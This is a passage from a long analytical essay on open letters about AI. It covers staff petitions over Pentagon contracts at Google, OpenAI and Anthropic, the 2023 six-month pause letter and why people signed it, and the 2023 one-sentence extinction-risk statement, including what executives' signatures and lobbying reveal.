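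California acted before Congress. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires the developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a federal whistleblower bill in May 2025. The signers deserve some credit for these measures, since one of them, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, but other people were pressing for the same protections.

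The thirteen signers had very little leverage of their own. Eight had already left, so they could not threaten to quit, and the signers' contracts kept them from using the information they had to bargain with.

### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

In late February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of those two companies accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports. The three firms in the first section face the same coordination problem.

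The organisers came from outside the companies and checked that every signer was a current employee. About half of the first 450 or so signed anonymously. Lee (2026) reports 223 signers on the Friday of the deadline, and ChatAI's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon AI Deal After Altman Calls Rollout ‘Opportunistic and Sloppy’* puts the eventual total at 894. Google had about 187,000 employees, most of whom do not work on AI, so the share of its AI researchers who signed must have been far higher than the company-wide 0.4 per cent.

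The letter could reassure staff at each company that people at the other agreed with them. But only the chief executives could make the promise that mattered, and the letter did not commit them. That Friday, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would keep the same limits as Anthropic. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he told a staff meeting that afternoon that a deal was emerging, and that OpenAI struck it within hours.

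OpenAI's staff did get some changes to the deal. Beatrice Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026) reported that by the following Tuesday Altman had called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new terms. These forbade the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, covered commercially bought data such as phone locations, and barred military intelligence agencies from using the systems without a separately negotiated change. They did not address autonomous weapons. At a meeting that day Altman told staff that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026). Customers were switching to Anthropic's Claude at the same time, so the staff letter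 was at most part of the reason for the changes. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned.

At Google, Turner collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a private petition to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for limits like Anthropic's. In March, Dean and more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the brief added to Pentagon officials' worries that Google might back out of a contract again. Turner takes some credit for the officials' hesitation because he recruited nearly half of the signers from Google DeepMind, and if he is right, he influenced the Pentagon more than his own company.

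The last letter went to Pichai on Monday 27 April, signed by more than 600 people, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. They argued that Google could neither see nor stop harmful uses in classified work, so "the only way to guarantee" that it had no part in them was to reject all such contracts. They also asked Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the classified deal at four o'clock that afternoon.

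The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. The parties agreed that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers who commented thought the wording imposed no enforceable duty. Google cannot veto a use and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, but it stopped bidding for a separate drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

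### Who can make a threat

Turner had built his campaign around people who are hard to replace. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers quit, because a few stars drive each AI team, so he concentrated on Dean. He also distrusted plans in which several senior people would threaten to leave together. If five people agree to go only if all five go, the company can offer one or two of them a retention bonus of, say, $15 million, and the rest will start to doubt the plan. OpenAI's staff did not have this weakness in 2023, because the company would still have lost about 90 per cent of its employees if 50 of the 747 had changed their minds.

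Dean had personally signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and he was still at Google when the company signed the contract. He left in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but has not publicly indicated that the contract was the reason. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least one binding limit. But a threat to resign can fail, and Google may have preferred losing its chief scientist to being treated like Anthropic.

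How much an employer stands to lose by agreeing probably matters more than how famous the signers are. Refusing Maven meant giving up $9 million. Refusing the Pentagon in 2026 could have brought a supply-chain designation, and Google was also fighting antitrust cases against the same administration. OpenAI lost little by its concession on surveillance, since the Pentagon accepted the new wording within days. OpenAI would have lost nothing by meeting the 2023 demand, because only the directors stood to lose by it.

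### Signing without consequences

A reader who commented on Turner's essay thought it was valuable to notice when people are "paying zero cost for their signaling of moral principle". Applied to staff letters, the argument is that employees sign freely when they expect neither punishment nor success. Employees who are sure the company will ignore the letter can feel that they have objected without having to decide whether they would accept a smaller bonus or a lost contract if it agreed.

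About a dozen of the 4,000 Maven signers resigned, or 0.3 per cent. When Turner wrote his essay in the summer of 2026, he knew of only one other person who had left over the Pentagon contract, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Liguori and another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, followed in October. The signers had not promised to resign, however.

Half of the early signers in February 2026 hid their names, as did four OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter, so they evidently expected signing openly to carry some risk. Anonymity removes most of that risk, though, so a verified anonymous signature is good evidence that an employee holds a view but weak evidence of what they would give up for it.

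The share of Google's staff who signed fell from about 5 per cent in 2018 to 0.5 per cent in 2026, as layoffs made jobs less secure. This fits the argument that fewer people sign when they have more to fear. But a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had never heard of the contract or the letter, and the 2026 demand to refuse all classified work was broader than the 2018 demand to cancel one project. Turner signed the 2026 letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

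The OpenAI letter of 2023 shows that an open letter can be powerful even when signing it carries little risk. Microsoft's job offers made it easy to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of the signers' principles. But the offers also made it easy for employees to leave, and the directors had to take that possibility seriously whatever the signers' motives were.

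## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model then available. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the AI principles of 2017, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Few of the signatories worked at the laboratories that would have had to stop, so they could not threaten to withdraw their labour, as OpenAI staff did that November. Nor were most of them giving up experiments of their own, as the biologists had in 1974.

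### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023 but was published on the 29th. The signers wanted an immediate six-month pause that covered every important developer and that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories would work with independent experts on shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers did not ask anyone to halt AI research in general or to withdraw existing products.

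The letter also asked for new laws and regulators, government tracking of very capable systems and of large amounts of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, compulsory audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. These requests had no six-month limit, and the press covered them much less than the pause.

OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signers quoted the sentence and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

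Nobody outside OpenAI could say exactly which training runs the pause covered. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted two days after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute suggested limiting the computation used in training, which is a reasonable proxy for how powerful a model will be. But OpenAI had kept secret how much it used for GPT-4, the letter's threshold, giving competition as one of its reasons. By contrast, the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 had described two types of experiment that any colleague would recognise.

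The pause would also have hurt OpenAI far more than its rivals, which could have kept working until they matched GPT-4. A rival nine months behind at the start would have been only three months behind at the end. The organisers answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. They were probably right, since Google did not announce a model that it presented as GPT-4's equal until December. Still, OpenAI had good reason to dislike a request that would have used up most of its lead.

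The organisers believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. This is the coordination problem of the three firms in the first section, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. According to Fortune (2023), the company heads who signed included Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, known for its image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small AI safety company. Neither firm had anything close to GPT-4. Each leading laboratory could learn from the signatures that many outsiders wanted a pause, but nothing about what its rivals would do.

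### Thirty thousand signatures or fifty thousand

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures on the day it came out. The institute cited more than 30,000 that September and again a year after publication, and its counter showed 31,810 in August 2026. But a study written in May 2023 gave a total of over 50,000.

The total fell by about 20,000 over a summer, most likely because the larger figure counts the names people submitted and the smaller one counts those left after the institute checked them. Anyone could fill in the web form. When the text leaked on social media before the planned release, strangers added false names, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. LeCun said that he had not signed and that he disagreed with the premise. The institute admitted the problem and tightened its checks.

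The number of signatures is weak evidence of expert opinion. By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,500 professors and more than 1,800 chief executives among the signers, but the owner of a two-person company can call himself a chief executive. The letter's credibility came from several hundred researchers and industry figures whom the institute had approached personally, weeks before publication. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had also advised on the text. The other signers saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

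### Why early signers signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of these early signers for their reasons. For a course in the spring of 2023, they emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find, plus nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because emails from an MIT address were sure to reach them. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses, 21 in conversation and the rest in writing. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they report that almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed.

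Some signers did not want a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, and he doubted that any signer expected a pause.

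Others agreed with the request. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody a chance to breathe. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought the signers had asked for too little. In his view, nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4, even if there was only a 1 per cent chance that they would wipe out humanity.

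A large majority of the signatories who gave their reasons did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. They worried about false information, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the pay and treatment of the workers who screen violent material for social media firms. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a letter, and that he signed because on average it matched his beliefs.

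The students sent two forms to signers without time for an interview. Both forms asked for ratings of the same ten statements from 1 to 5. One statement was that an AI moratorium was necessary, and another was that it would happen. Signers also rated whether the letter's text reflected their own thoughts and whether they believed the signers were largely united. The appendix charts the ratings for each statement. At most 37 people answered, so one person changes any result by about three percentage points or more, and not much can be learned from the charts about signers in general. The interviews are more useful because they include signers' reasons.

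Struckman and Kupiec group the aims of signers who didn't expect a pause by the audience each signer had in mind. Some were thinking of the developers, and many of these signers sympathised with the companies. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought that the companies had no wish to destroy the world but could not trust each other to stop. Reiner suggested that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". A manager who delays a model normally has to defend the loss to investors, and to colleagues who fear being overtaken. Once a thousand experts have publicly asked for a delay, the manager can present it as the responsible choice. This could work without any agreement between companies, though it helps only managers who already want to be careful. Reiner believed that companies had slowed down somewhat, but admitted that nobody could know. Perilli was sceptical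 that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would let a group of academics get in the way.

Winfield thought that regulation would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Perilli saw the letter as the only way to get so much attention from the press and officials. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, expected little from governments, which in his experience understood technology only as a source of tax.

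The third audience was the public. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more predictable, said he would be happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed. Despite his objections to the text, Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders had agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

It is unclear how typical these people were. The students contacted signers (and one retired Microsoft vice-president who had not signed), so the study can't show what researchers who refused to sign were thinking. Of the 143 people they emailed, 37 contributed. Even if all 37 had thought a pause hopeless, the share among the 143 could be anywhere from 26 to 100 per cent. Signers with doubts may also have been more eager to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after a month in which no laboratory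 had stopped, and this could have affected what people remembered expecting in March.

Even so, this is better evidence than exists for most open letters. The students questioned the contributors within weeks and let them read and approve how the paper represented them. A reader who saw Vardi's name on the list could fairly infer that he was worried about the speed of AI development. The reader might naturally also have inferred that he feared for human survival and wanted a pause, but neither was true.

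### What Musk and Tegmark expected

Elon Musk, the most famous signer, funded and advised the institute, according to Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*. In June 2023 he told a technology conference in Paris that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to say, for the record, that there should be one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Szilard had given much the same reason in 1945, but he wrote it down before he knew the outcome, and he had no competing bomb project.

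Musk did have a competing project. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, almost three weeks before the letter came out, and he launched it in July. A company starting from nothing could have hired staff, bought chips and trained models for six months without coming near GPT-4. The pause would therefore have barely affected xAI while holding back OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded and left. His signature doesn't show whether he was afraid of AI or only wanted time to catch up. His warnings about AI over the previous decade are better evidence that the fear was real. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he supported such a slowdown in September 2026, which is also better evidence because by then he had a large AI company of his own to slow down.

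When the six months ended, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said people had been afraid to voice their anxiety in case others called them Luddites, and his main goal had been to "legitimize" the conversation. He gave *The Guardian* a similar account the same week, adding that many executives had told him privately that they wanted to slow down but felt trapped in a race. The executives risked nothing by telling him this in private.

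Tegmark's account is hard to reconcile with what the institute published in March. In a list of questions and answers, the institute responded to one about what it expected in six months by saying that the "central hope" was for the companies to pause. It cited the Asilomar moratorium as proof that such pauses could work. Perhaps Tegmark hoped for a pause without expecting one. The institute knew of letters that had failed, because the newsletter announcing the pause letter, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, also explained why the Franck Report and Szilard's petition were still relevant.

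Tegmark's claim that publicity was the main aim is fairly credible, because ordinary signers had told Struckman and Kupiec the same thing months earlier, when they had less reason to save face. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, also said in September that he had backed the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded.

Signing for the sake of publicity makes it harder to tell what signers believe. Leahy, who signed, later objected to a related habit in an essay with Gabe. They had met many people who thought it would be best to stop progress towards human-level AI, but who campaigned for milder measures because they judged a stop infeasible. Leahy and Gabe consider such tact a form of lying. Among the pause letter's signers, Koppel wanted to go further than the letter's demands and Perilli wanted less, but the list of names showed neither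 position.

### What the laboratories did

No laboratory announced a pause. In April 2023 Sam Altman complained at an MIT event that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that an early version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the company would not do so for some time. In May he told senators that the company had no plans to start training it within six months.

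If Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI did more or less what the signers asked for most of the six months, without having agreed to it. This was hardly a concession, because OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022, spent the following months testing it, and was selling products built on it in spring 2023. Altman also gave outsiders no way to check his claim, though the signers had asked for a verifiable pause. By November 2023 he said that work on GPT-5 had begun, and OpenAI released it in August 2025.

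Google went ahead with the kind of training the signers had asked laboratories to pause. In May 2023 it announced that it was training a model called Gemini, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. In April, Anthropic told investors that it planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then in existence, according to a pitch document obtained by TechCrunch. Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The companies had been racing since the success of ChatGPT the previous winter, and there is no sign that the letter made anyone go faster, although Gizmodo (2023) described the supposed pause as "more like a firing gun".

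### Hearings and laws

*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published by the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, reports that since March the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. These events also came after ChatGPT had reached a hundred million users, which would have worried politicians even without the letter.

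The letter's influence is clearest in the European Parliament. On 17 April, twelve members working on the EU's AI Act, including the two who led the negotiations, published their own open letter. They disagreed with some of the institute's more alarmist statements but endorsed its core message. They called for a world summit on very powerful AI and promised rules for such systems within the Act. Britain hosted a summit that November. By then the investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, was running the British government's new AI taskforce.

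In the United States, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May beside Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed the letter. Senators asked both men about the moratorium. Altman replied that this was the wrong way to frame the issue, because what mattered was the safety standards a model had to pass, and he questioned what anyone would do after the six months. In July, Bengio and Russell testified to the same subcommittee. The letter probably helped make its signers obvious choices as witnesses. But when the White House met with company heads on 4 May, it invited Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of whose leaders had signed.

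Governments later defined the kind of threshold that the signers had left vague. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Both measures resemble the tracking of powerful systems that the signers had requested. Neither mentions the letter, however, and the EU had been debating how to treat general-purpose AI since before GPT-4 existed. Neither measure stops anyone from training a model, and President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

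The day after the letter appeared, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, cited it in urging governments to adopt the agency's guidelines on AI ethics. UNESCO had issued those guidelines in 2021, so the letter gave it an occasion to repeat existing advice.

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks until it had made changes. The authority relied on European privacy law, which allowed it to impose fines, rather than on the letter, and it acted against one company in one country.

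### Objections from several directions

The most pointed criticism came from researchers the signers had cited. The letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days that they had warned in that paper against the kind of language the signers now used about "digital minds". They argued that it credited machines with an agency they lacked, and so distracted readers from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text. They agreed with a few of the recommendations, including watermarks. According to PopSci's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender accepted that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone had built a mind.

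The institute answered that concern about future systems did not exclude concern about present harms, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews support this for the signers, many of whom shared Gebru's worries. The institute's answer is weaker against the complaint about emphasis. The letter's opening questions are about propaganda, automation, replacement and loss of control, and leave out the harms to workers and to the people whose data the companies used, which most concerned Gebru and her colleagues. However, the signers were closer to the truth than their critics about how capable the systems would become. Calling GPT-4 "human-competitive at general tasks" was generous in 2023, but the description has long been accurate for its successors.

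Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical case against the letter on the day it came out. They argued that for each danger it described, there was a real and more pressing one. For example, they worried more about people relying too much on inaccurate tools than about deliberate disinformation. They also rejected the comparison with human cloning and other technologies that society had paused. They expected attempts to contain language models to fail because the models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the cost is falling quickly, and the knowledge is already widespread. They preferred to regulate the products that companies build with the models.

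This is right about models in general but less convincing about the most advanced ones, the only ones the signers wanted to stop. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, by Altman's account, and required thousands of specialised chips that few companies could get. But falling costs do limit what a pause can achieve. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, a $100 million model would cost $1 million two years later. A moratorium on the most expensive training runs would delay the first arrival of each new ability, but the ability would still spread afterwards.

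Many critics doubted that anyone could enforce a pause across borders. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, did not sign because he thought the research would happen in China instead. Sundar Pichai called the problem one of collective action and guessed that the organisers had meant the letter as a conversation starter, which was close to what Tegmark later said. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable". In July the British Computer Society, a professional body, published its own open letter describing AI as a force for good, and Fortune (2023) reported that the society thought a pause would help bad actors.

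Tegmark replied that lobbyists exaggerated the Chinese threat to block regulation. He argued that China's government had restricted its own AI companies more than America had because it feared that a company might build something able to overthrow it. If so, China might agree to a pause, but there is little reason to expect it to observe one that nobody in Beijing had proposed. The organisers had included China only under the phrase "all key actors" and named no one to negotiate with it.

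Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, wrote in *Time* magazine that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that making superhuman AI safe could take decades, and that everyone would die if somebody built it before then. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments, enforced if necessary by air strikes on illegal data centres. He still thought the letter was better than nothing and respected the people who had signed it.

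Yudkowsky and Altman agreed that six months was the wrong length, and the organisers admitted that the governance measures they wanted would take longer. The letter did ask for "at least" six months, and a short pause might have made a longer one easier by showing that the companies could coordinate. But the only condition the signers and the institute gave for resuming training was the existence of safety rules that nobody had yet written. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 had promised a meeting at which it could end.

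Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, dismissed the letter as "virtue signalling" (Axios, *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023). He had an interest in doing so, since his own AI company, Inflection, raised $1.3 billion during the six months. The charge is partly fair, because most signers gave up nothing and expected no pause, but it is less fair to people like Winfield, who signed to get regulators to act. Axios judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI. As some evidence of that change, many leading figures who had not signed the letter, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction at the end of May, though it did not call for a pause (Meyer, 2023). They may have been more willing to speak because the pause letter came first, or because the new statement didn't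 ask them to stop anything.

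## The 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." More than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter.

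The signers addressed no one in particular and did not say how AI might cause extinction, who should prevent it or what they would do themselves. Hypertext pointed out that the laboratories whose leaders signed did not promise to stop developing their models.

### Why it was so short

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge. He later told Canadian members of parliament that for most of his career human extinction had been "a taboo topic" in the field, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it.

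In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. A researcher who worries in private may take her colleagues' silence as a sign that they are not worried, while they draw the same conclusion from hers. A public list of names shows all of them that others share their concern. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, describing the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private.

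Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which dangers were most likely or how to prevent them, and that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hendrycks also kept the statement short because in a longer text "people might object to small details".

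Altman thought the pause letter was technically vague, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little, and neither signed it. Both signed the one-sentence statement, Yudkowsky according to *Statement on AI Risk* (Worley, 2023). Hendrycks hoped that policies would follow once people accepted that there was a problem.

People who put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent and people who put it at 0.1 per cent could both sign the statement. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.1 per cent chance amounts to eight million expected deaths, slightly more than the official worldwide toll of Covid-19. The signatures therefore show that the signers thought the risk worth serious attention, but not how likely they thought it was.

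The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month. The text then reached the major laboratories, where some employees signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the pause letter's organisers. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

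No leader from Meta signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) drew attention to this. As in 1945, the news included who had not signed.

### Three readings of an executive's signature

Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were all competing to build the technology they had warned about. They may have been sincerely afraid, wanted rules that would suit their companies, or been advertising how powerful their products were, and any one of them could have had more than one of these motives.

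An executive's signature on the statement is weak evidence that the executive fears extinction. Suppose a reader starts by putting the chance of that fear at 50 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of executives who fear extinction would sign, as would 60 per cent of those who don't, because signing requires little of them and attracts attention. A signature would then raise the reader's estimate only to 60 per cent. Now suppose the statement had also bound signers to let outside inspectors delay their releases, and that 30 per cent of the fearful and 3 per cent of the others would have signed. A signature would then raise the estimate to 91 per cent.

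The executives wrote and spoke about AI's dangers before any of them had a chatbot to sell, which is better evidence of their sincerity. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and also signed the statement, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, when the company was a small start-up. Amodei co-wrote a paper in 2016 on how AI systems could cause accidents.

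An executive who sincerely fears AI may still build it if he expects rivals to continue regardless and thinks it safer to stay in front, as in the example of the three firms. How a company divides its resources is a better test of sincerity than whether it keeps building. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. Within a year both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The other, Ilya Sutskever, had signed the extinction statement.

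Critics suspected the executives of seeking regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had asked the Senate for a government agency that would license the most capable models. Licensing can protect established companies because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If satisfying the agency cost $20 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of a billion-dollar budget but all of a start-up's $20 million budget. However, Altman and two colleagues had proposed exempting smaller companies and open-source projects whose models stayed below a capability threshold.

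If the companies wanted strict rules, either from fear or to keep out competitors, we would expect them to have kept supporting such rules, but their record is mixed.

| Date | Proposed rule | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | EU AI Act | OpenAI told officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. Altman warned in May 2023 that it might leave the EU, then took this back |
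| May 2023 | American licences for the most capable models | Altman asked for them |
| August 2024 | California bill SB 1047, with safety duties for the developers of the costliest models | OpenAI and Google opposed it. Amodei wrote, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| May 2025 | Government approval before a model's release | Altman told senators it would be "disastrous" |
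| 2025 | Ban on state AI laws for ten years | Anthropic opposed the ban, whereas OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| Summer 2025 | EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Meta refused |

Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU six days before he signed the extinction statement. He wanted regulation in general but objected to the EU's AI Act, the most advanced example of it.

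SB 1047 was the closest the companies came to a legal duty to prevent catastrophes. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leading laboratories and spared most newcomers. A company afraid of extinction therefore had more reason to want it than a company hoping to keep out competitors. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government, but the following year Altman argued against federal approval too. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill, which the governor vetoed.

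OpenAI's lobbying is therefore consistent with a preference for light rules it can influence, whatever its chief executive fears. That is also a form of regulatory capture, though many critics had suspected a plot to crush start-ups. Anthropic's lobbying is easier to reconcile with a sincere warning, since it supported some rules that its competitors opposed. Google's lobbying falls somewhere in between, and Hassabis did not set that policy alone.

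The argument that the statement was advertising is that a technology powerful enough to cause extinction would seem worth buying or investing in. Meyer thought the statement appealed to Altman and Amodei because it emphasized AI's power without limiting their future options. But if advertising were the main motive, Meta should have signed too, since it also had models to promote. Many of the signers had nothing to sell, and Hinton had just given up a job at Google. Hendrycks also said that industry leaders had long voiced the same fears in private, which advertising would not explain. Investor presentations that used extinction as a selling point, or warnings that stopped when they began to hurt sales, would be stronger evidence for advertising.

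The signatories were probably sincere about the danger, especially those who had written about it for years. The record does not show that they would accept the limits such a danger would seem to justify, and OpenAI's record suggests that it would not.

### Quotations in London, Brussels and New York

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). Until then his policy had been relaxed. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), published the day after the statement, noted that in March the government had promised a "pro-innovation" approach.

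Eight days after the statement, the UK government announced a world summit on AI safety. In the announcement, which Business News Wales reprinted as *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), officials mentioned the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts". On 12 June, Sunak appeared beside Hassabis at London Tech Week, where someone asked whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he talked about jobs and misuse, then said some people would call certain risks existential.

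António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further the same day. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing* (Guterres, 2023), he said the alarm bells over AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and asked the world to take the warnings seriously. He told reporters that the experts had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) then attributed the comparison to Guterres himself. The signers had named nuclear war as another risk that deserved priority, but they had not claimed that the two risks were equally large. The exaggeration began with the organisers, who headed their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

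Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the whole sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She went on to call for the quick adoption of the AI Act and for a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. An Italian mailing-list post, Nexa's *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, called the quotation a textbook case of regulatory capture. The charge is weak with regard to the Act, because the Commission had proposed the law in April 2021 and OpenAI had lobbied to soften it.

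Sunak also quoted the sentence in full on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), and argued that when "so many of the biggest developers" warned of these risks, leaders had a responsibility to act. Here the executives' names clearly mattered more than the professors'. Sunak told the public not to lose sleep over extinction and declined to "rush to regulate", but he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, saying companies should not be left "marking their own homework". He used the developers' warning to justify government testing, without accepting the licensing that Altman had proposed.

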